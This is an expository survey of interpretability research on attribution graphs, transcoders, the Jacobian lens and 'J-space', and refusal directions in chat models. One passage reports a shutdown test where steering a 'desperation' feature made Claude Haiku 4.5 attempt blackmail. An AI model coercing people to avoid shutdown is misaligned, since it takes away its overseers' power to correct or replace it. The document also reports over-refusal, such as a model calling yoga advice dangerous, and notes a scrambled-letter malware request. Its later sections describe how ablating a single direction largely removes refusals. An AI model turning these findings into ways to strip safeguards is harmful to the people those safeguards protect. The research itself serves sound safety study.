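For a single graph, researchers can measure how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. In one example, this share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs the features mostly explain. Pruning the graph typically lowers completeness by about 20%. In one acronym graph, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the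 default setting.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that particular mechanisms exist. They say the selection is biased and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

This is a serious problem for coverage because the prompts on which graphs work may differ systematically from those on which they fail. A transcoder learns from a broad sample of text and is likely to do worse on unusual inputs. For example, when Haiku was given a malware request written in scrambled letters, error nodes hid most of its processing. A researcher who collected only readable graphs of refusal might leave out the prompts that attackers use.

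Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find them. An ordinary graph of the Michael Jordan prompt would not include these features, so someone would need to suspect that they mattered before looking for them.

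### What attention tracing added

The original method freezes attention, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the "Sally" in the output. It leaves out the matching step that makes an induction head work.

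Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two tokens, the one doing the attending and the one it might attend to. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢ · Wuⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

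Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending token, bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the other token, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to the other token.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many interventions were enough, so other heads had probably been compensating.

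Attention tracing also revealed a mechanism that recurs across quite different prompts. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used one set of heads that respond when two things match and another set that respond when they conflict. The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign in either case that the model worked out the right answer and compared it with the one in the question, which is what they had expected. They do not yet know what range of claims these heads can check.

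The method has drawbacks. It uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so influences through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Error nodes still block some paths. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers could show that "correct answer" features directed attention to the right option, but not how the model worked out which option was correct. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, now lets anyone generate graphs that include attention.

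### Transcoders that compute the answer another way

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still arrive at it differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned these two pieces for each number. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this list and wrote the answer directly.

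The original network processes this list like any other, so the new feature describes a mechanism the network does not have. The transcoder learned it because training rewards using few features, and it can represent the whole list with one feature instead of three. In the toy model, Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. However, Olah does not expect an exact match to be desirable in a model that uses superposition.

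Cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to take shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features formed a lookup table mapping inputs directly to answers. Per-layer transcoders, by contrast, recovered both steps.

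This happens because writing to extra layers adds little to a feature's penalty. The usual penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so writing equally to N layers incurs only about √N times the penalty of writing to one. Computing an intermediate step with new features adds a larger penalty. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

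The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. In a graph from per-layer transcoders, "sell" came mostly from general features for present-tense verbs and for words about selling, with a small contribution from memorisation. In a graph from a cross-layer transcoder, the model seemed to have memorised the text. The verb features from the first graph were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, and steering with them changed the form of the verb in an invented licence. This favours the first explanation, though the researchers accept that nobody knows the true circuit.

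A commenter on the work cares about such errors only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard suits a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour, but applying it to the toy network would require inputs other than the 16 the transcoder was trained on. The error also affects some conclusions more than others. A bias towards collapsing steps makes an intermediate step such as Texas harder to find, so it gives little reason to doubt one that interventions have confirmed. But it makes a graph without intermediate steps poor evidence that a model memorised its answer.

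### Connections that hold on every prompt

Each edge in an attribution graph depends partly on the prompt and partly on the model's fixed weights. For two features connected directly through the residual stream, w(s → t) is the virtual weight between them, which is the same on every prompt, so only the source's activation varies. The part of an edge that passes through attention heads also depends on which tokens the heads attend to, and this changes from prompt to prompt.

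A complete table of virtual weights may not give the general account that single graphs lack, because it would also include interference weights, many of them between features that are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

To filter them out, they weighted each virtual weight V by how active the two features are together:

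TWERA(i → j) = V(i → j) × average of (aᵢaⱼ) ÷ average of aⱼ

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose a source feature has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 4 on four tokens. One target has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and a virtual weight of 3 from the source. The source and this target are never active on the same token, so the score is 0. A second target has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and a virtual weight of only 0.5. The product of its activation and the source's averages 4 across the tokens, and its own activation averages 1, so the score is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1 = 2.

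Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense when the researchers ranked them this way. However, the score can be high even where the virtual weight is tiny. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together and their connection scores close to zero. The score could therefore miss the suppression of Haiku's "can't answer" features.

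Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a general account in a small domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit from 6 and 9, another estimates the size of the total, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

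They then looked at virtual weights between features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, so in this case findings from one prompt did extend to an account of the whole task. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from a feature for 6 + 9 and another for 7 + 8.

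It helped that the researchers could run every possible sum and plot exactly when each feature was active. When they had labelled the same features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a feature for "6 + 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for refusal features to be worse, because nobody can list every harmful request and there is no formula for how a refusal feature should respond to each one.

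Even the account of addition may miss structure. *The Circuits Research Landscape* cites evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Transcoders break this smooth shape into many separate features, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a similar result for how GPT-2 picks a year later than the one in the prompt. The transcoder captured relevant structure but divided the computation differently from an earlier study of the same task. Some features worked only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task.

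### Predicting the effect of a change

A graph predicts what happens when researchers alter a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of an effect's size and direction were reasonably good one layer after a change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but errors grew over later layers. Most of the case studies only tested whether large groups of features had roughly the expected effect, and the researchers usually reported the layer range where the effect was strongest.

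Virtual weights can improve predictions about which features affect a model's output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

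The features' strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, explained the difference. The feature that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other connected to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would matter for a question about the code for green. Inhibiting it did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

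They repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where only one in each group changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one, and scored it by

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 0.5.

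| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based on the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, although the researchers had chosen groups in which those descriptions looked alike. Adding downstream connections helped, but even with all the information the ranking was far from reliable. Ten groups is also a small sample.

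They also tried the idea on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that a company will shut it down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one led to features for acting on it. The others led to features for talking about it. Only steering with the first made the model attempt blackmail. The connections therefore helped identify a feature that can cause the behaviour and that an auditor could monitor. The experiment does not show that this feature would be responsible if a model chose blackmail without steering.

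All these predictions concern changes to activations while the weights stay fixed. After further training, researchers would have to check that the transcoder still fitted the model before relying on an old graph.

### Comparing graphs across many prompts

Graphs of different prompts are hard to merge because the same job can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse because their features were more specific. Grouping features by hand hides these differences within one graph, but researchers then have to decide whether a group on one prompt is the same as a group on another.

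Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, wrote a rule to identify planning features automatically in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which is right only before a word like "accountant". The rule counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before "an" and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least half of its top examples.

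Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Ablating its planning features worsened its answers on these prompts, and multiplying their activity by five improved its answers on prompts it had got wrong. Freezing all other features made these effects much weaker, so the planning features worked largely through later ones. The graph's account therefore held across a set of prompts, but only those where "an" was correct. Changing the planning features made almost no difference where "a" was correct, probably because the model writes "a" by default.

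A better-known example of planning did not carry over to Qwen. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line and wrote a line that led up to that word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen on 985 opening lines. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

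Haiku is a different model from Qwen and a more capable one, so this does not contradict the original finding. But it shows that "language models plan their rhymes" would have been too broad a conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even within Qwen, planning relies on different mechanisms for different tasks instead of one general ability.

Even the Mary and John task may not have a single circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method finds which signals make each head attend where it does, and doesn't need a transcoder. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, and heads in different clusters received different signals and identified the right name in different ways. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes in wording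 in Pythia-160M. When the researchers translated the task, the models used many of the same components in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to the language.

These results explain how a circuit can seem general when researchers describe it by its components but specific when they describe it by the signals those components send. They also suggest that researchers could trace many prompts, cluster the resulting circuits and explain each cluster. This approach is still limited by how many signals researchers can interpret. By one statistical test, short descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

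Researchers can also look for structural patterns across many graphs without interpreting each one. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between the graphs of correct and faulty steps. Such differences could help flag errors on new problems, but researchers using this method do not observe the reasoning circuits themselves.

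To apply any of this to refusal, researchers would have to decide what the graph should explain, since a refusal has no single decisive token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction for the refusal by contrasting examples, then tracing back from that direction instead of from a token. This would combine a method that starts from whole concepts with one that starts from parts. Each graph would still cover only one prompt, so researchers would have to compare graphs from many kinds of request to learn whether the model activates that direction in one way or several.

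## Whether models have a level of their own between circuits and behaviour

Researchers who trace circuits or contrast examples usually choose the level they describe, by deciding which parts to connect or which concept to look for. But a model may also have a level of its own, if many of its circuits store their results in a common format that other circuits can use. Researchers could then explain a behaviour by the results stored in that format, and ask separately which circuits produced them.

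*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) reports evidence of a level between circuits and behaviour. The researchers looked for internal representations of words that a model is disposed to output, now or later. They found that these representations also hold steps of reasoning that never appear in the model's output.

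The title refers to global workspace theory, according to which the human brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation, such as those that recognise faces or maintain posture. A small part of the information they produce enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. A person can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Scientists developed the theory to explain consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues borrow only its claims about how the brain uses information.

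### The Jacobian lens and J-space

An older tool, the logit lens, takes a vector from the middle of a model and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token. This works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because later layers change how the model encodes information.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what those layers do on average. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry here gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer n, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

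Jₙ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t)

Here h(n, t) is the residual stream at layer n and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may say well after the current token. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

scores = W · norm(Jₙh)

where norm is the usual rescaling step and W is the unembedding, the table that scores each token.

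Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. The later layers swap the numbers, and the last step then scores "spider" by the first and "piano" by the second. For an activation of (0, 3) before the swap, the logit lens gives "piano" because it applies the last step directly. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation to (3, 0) to account for the swap, so it gives "spider".

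An activation's effect depends partly on the prompt. Attribution graphs keep these prompt-specific effects, while the lens removes them by averaging over many prompts, which leaves one fixed table per layer that researchers can apply to any prompt.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so researchers could write any activation as some mixture of these directions. J-space therefore includes only mixtures of a few:

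c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no negative c and k usually at most 25

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest mixture of this kind.

Researchers can also use the directions to replace one concept with another. If an activation has strength c₁ along the direction v₁ and c₂ along v₂, they swap the two strengths:

h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

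### Report, control and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether J-space has five properties that the theory attributes to the brain's workspace. The first is that the model can report what J-space contains. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby".

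This is partly built in, since the lens selects directions that affect what a model says. For a harder test, the researchers used representations found without the lens, by averaging the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept. They split each representation into its J-space component, which typically carried 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. The 5% fell to zero when they kept the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers.

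The second property is deliberate control. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Part of this effect is priming, because mentioning a concept put it in J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. But the task also affects what enters J-space. When the model read a passage in the past tense, "past" appeared in the lens if the model was asked when the events happened, but not if it only had to predict the next word. It predicted a word in the right tense either way.

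The third is silent reasoning. On 50 two-step questions like the one about spiders, swapping the unspoken middle step for another produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't already contain some of "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth. The steps of longer chains also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

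The fourth property, flexible use, matters most for a shared format. A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may handle small numbers outside J-space or represent them in a way the lens does not capture.

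### Tasks that bypass J-space

The fifth property is selectivity. In the brain, routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
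| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The model must have had information about the language in every task, but it took that information from J-space in only some of them. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those that the swap did not affect. So, as with a probe, finding a word in the lens does not show that the task depends on it.

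In other cases the information appears in J-space only when a task requires it there. Language models can break lines of text at the right width, which requires some count of characters. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping all the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines.

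Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position in a band of layers. They spared words the model was about to say, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment or finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. On maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

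The researchers describe the unaffected tasks as automatic, but they cannot predict which tasks those will be. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, but it got much worse at trivia questions without options. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined for language models as independent of J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space would then be true by definition, and it would not help predict whether a new task, such as refusal, would be affected.

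### How many circuits could share J-space

In the middle layers, about 25 J-space directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an independent guide to the research, warns that the 10% figure does not mean J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

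Even 25 directions may represent only a few ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, J-space contained only about six of the words it had read at a time, with one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in J-space after it had read the first few, including those it had not reached. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens displays as many separate words.

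In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, Neel Nanda explains why a model would benefit from a shared format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether his sport is relevant, and many later computations might use that fact. If every circuit that identifies a concept writes it in the same direction, any other circuit can read it there. Suppose 10 circuits can identify a country and 16 others use the result. Connecting each pair separately would take 160 links, but a shared direction would take only 26. Nanda expects concepts that only one circuit uses to remain outside the shared format.

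The model's weights are consistent with this. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP responds to an input along a given direction. In the middle layers, the response to J-space directions was up to about 10 times the response to random directions. The response to the directions that individual neurons write was about the same as the response to random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary patterns.

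Certain attention heads also carry J-space content from one position to another. The researchers selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers by how strongly and accurately they copied J-space directions. They then added a concept to J-space while the model read a question, and asked the model to identify the concept. It succeeded in 54% of trials with the heads intact and 9% after the researchers ablated them. Ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce its success. In ordinary text, ablating the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

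These findings could make attribution graphs easier to compare. Different features can do the same job on different prompts. If those features all write to one J-space direction, researchers could compare the prompts by what reaches that direction, even though the circuits leading to it differ.

However, part of the evidence may be a result of how the lens works. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues of the nonprofit Eleos AI Research point out that the lens picks directions with large effects on later output, so we should expect those directions to be unusually influential inside the model. They accept that models have a privileged set of representations but are less sure that these form one connected system, because separate mechanisms might make different concepts available for different purposes.

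Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by testing sparse autoencoder features, and find that MLPs respond most to those closest to J-space. But they used the lens to judge closeness, so the comparison is not fully independent of it. The Spanish experiment is harder to explain as a selection effect. One might expect a direction chosen for its influence on output to influence all output, including the language of the next sentence, but the direction in this experiment did not affect that language.

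### Limits of the lens and of the comparison with the brain

The lens can only show concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words of any length. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of Swan Lake's composer, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But the extension sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer too early.

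The lens also shows concepts without the relations between them. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" would not reveal who bit whom. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and most from the first third of the layers are noise. The model may have nothing reportable in those layers, or the lens may be failing to read what is there.

Later versions of the lens have reduced the noise. *R-lens* calculates the slopes differently, which gives clearer results in early layers and reveals some relevant concepts that the original misses. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which includes this change. It also groups the activations at each layer into clusters, estimates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It still produces one table per layer, but it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably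 than either earlier lens. A better lens makes J-space easier to read, but it cannot show relations that a list of words leaves out.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, regard J-space as a close functional parallel to the global workspace, but they also point out differences. In the brain, a weak stimulus causes activity that soon dies away, while a slightly stronger one can set off a sudden, self-sustaining response across many regions. They call this response ignition, and their first draft noted that nobody had shown it in J-space.

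Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they were close to those for one country or the other. This resembles the sudden switch of ignition, but not the sustained activity that follows it in the brain.

That activity depends on recurrence, the loops through which brain regions keep signalling to each other. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a token, but its many layers can serve some of the same functions, and it can write down a result and read it again later. When a behaviour unfolds over many tokens, much of the relevant information may therefore be in the text or at earlier positions, and the J-space at any one position will hold only part of it.

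### Replications on open models

Nanda and two students built the lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and tested it. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, but the results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. Experiments on translation and spelling errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. The failures may be due to mistakes in the setup or to Qwen being less capable than Claude.

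The two-step questions show how a replication can seem to succeed for the wrong reason. Swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Qwen may represent France and Paris as the same "Frenchness" plus a direction for countries or capitals, in which case swapping the country also swaps most of the answer. In Claude, the two kinds of swap differ in depth, which counts against this explanation.

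The guide *J-Space* also tried the spider example on the 34-layer open model Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. On the much older GPT-2, *J-Lens* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, even after the author built it from five times as many sequences. A small model may have no workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how J-space changes with a model's size.

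There is little evidence yet on how well the lens works as a detector. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, where Nanda posted the same assessment, used it to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but the difference was too small to meet the standard the commenter had set beforehand. Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of odd behaviour, which researchers should then check by other means. Gurnee and colleagues have also used it to look for signs of deception and to measure the effects of a new kind of training.

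### What J-space explains and what it leaves to circuits

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. The lens can show that a model has arrived at "spider", but not how the model got there from "spins webs" or how it looks up the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say they have not found what causes a representation to enter J-space.

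The variables still explain something, since the high-level account "The model identifies the animal, then recalls its number of legs" correctly predicted what most of the swaps would do. Causal abstraction tests accounts of this kind. Researchers can use the lens to find candidate variables for such an account in the model's own activity instead of guessing them in advance, but they can only find variables that the vocabulary has a word for.

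A variable may occasionally describe a process the model is about to carry out. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that these tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, and the steering may simply have damaged the model, but they suggest that Qwen represents the need to interpret a sentence before interpreting it.

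Researchers could start from J-space when tracing the circuits behind refusal. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising the risk, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in Claude's J-space while it is still reading the message. Researchers could trace back from "dangerous" to find what activates it, and remove it to see whether the model's response changes. If a model still refused a harmful request after they removed such words, its refusals might bypass J-space, as writing in Spanish does, or depend on a concept that has no single token. Researchers would need to find the circuits that produce the refusal to tell which explanation is right.

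## Refusal, from single directions to circuits

Researchers have studied refusal as both a direction and a circuit more than almost any other behaviour. If the two accounts fit together, the circuit should show which parts of a model write the direction, which parts read it, and when changing the direction will fail to change the model's behaviour.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's instruction, then kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

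The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer when the researchers ablated the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Ablation hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models. Accuracy on TruthfulQA did fall, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are similar to topics that models refuse to discuss.

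In the three Llama-2 models, the effect of ablation depended heavily on the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 80% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 23% when it had the default one. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Some of Llama-2's refusals therefore don't seem to depend on this one direction.

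Arditi and colleagues also said they did not know what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, or something hard to name. They called it the refusal direction because changing it affects whether the model refuses.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could reflect either whether the model classifies a request as harmful or whether it will refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens.

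| Request | Resembles, at the end of the instruction | Resembles, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Other harmful requests | Other accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | Other harmless requests | Other refused requests |

The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each position, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

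Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

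A reader of the researchers' post about the work pointed out that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer, not say "No". The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. In one small model, a sparse autoencoder split the refusal direction into features for ways of speaking, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening word of the refusal, and the causal effect came through that word.

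*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also separates harm from refusal, in a multilingual model. The signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and almost at right angles to the harm signal. This could explain how a model can detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others. When the researchers added the harm direction in a middle layer, its effect faded before the output, so detecting harm does not always lead a model to refuse.

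*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) concerns models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With a single pass, one model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm, as measured by a probe, but only 16% of its tendency to refuse. Its ability on other tasks fell to 40%, so general damage probably explains part of the drop in refusal. Refusal clearly fell faster than task ability in only one of the three models tested.

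### Why several directions can control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions instead of calculating them from averages. They rewarded a direction for causing refusals when added, for preventing them when ablated, and for leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged when ablated. They then looked for whole sets of such directions, of the form

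r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no negative λ

where the b's are at right angles to each other. Geometrically, this set is a cone. With two b's, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

Directions at right angles may still depend on each other. When the researchers ablated one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute from the altered residual stream. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one left the strength of the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a greater effect, and with four or more, the effect was greater than that of ablating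 the direction calculated from averages.

This is evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but the researchers trained all the directions on the same target responses. Training can also find directions that a model barely uses, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed with their false variables. But Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding text to a prompt can weaken one of their independent directions, so the model's input can at least affect it.

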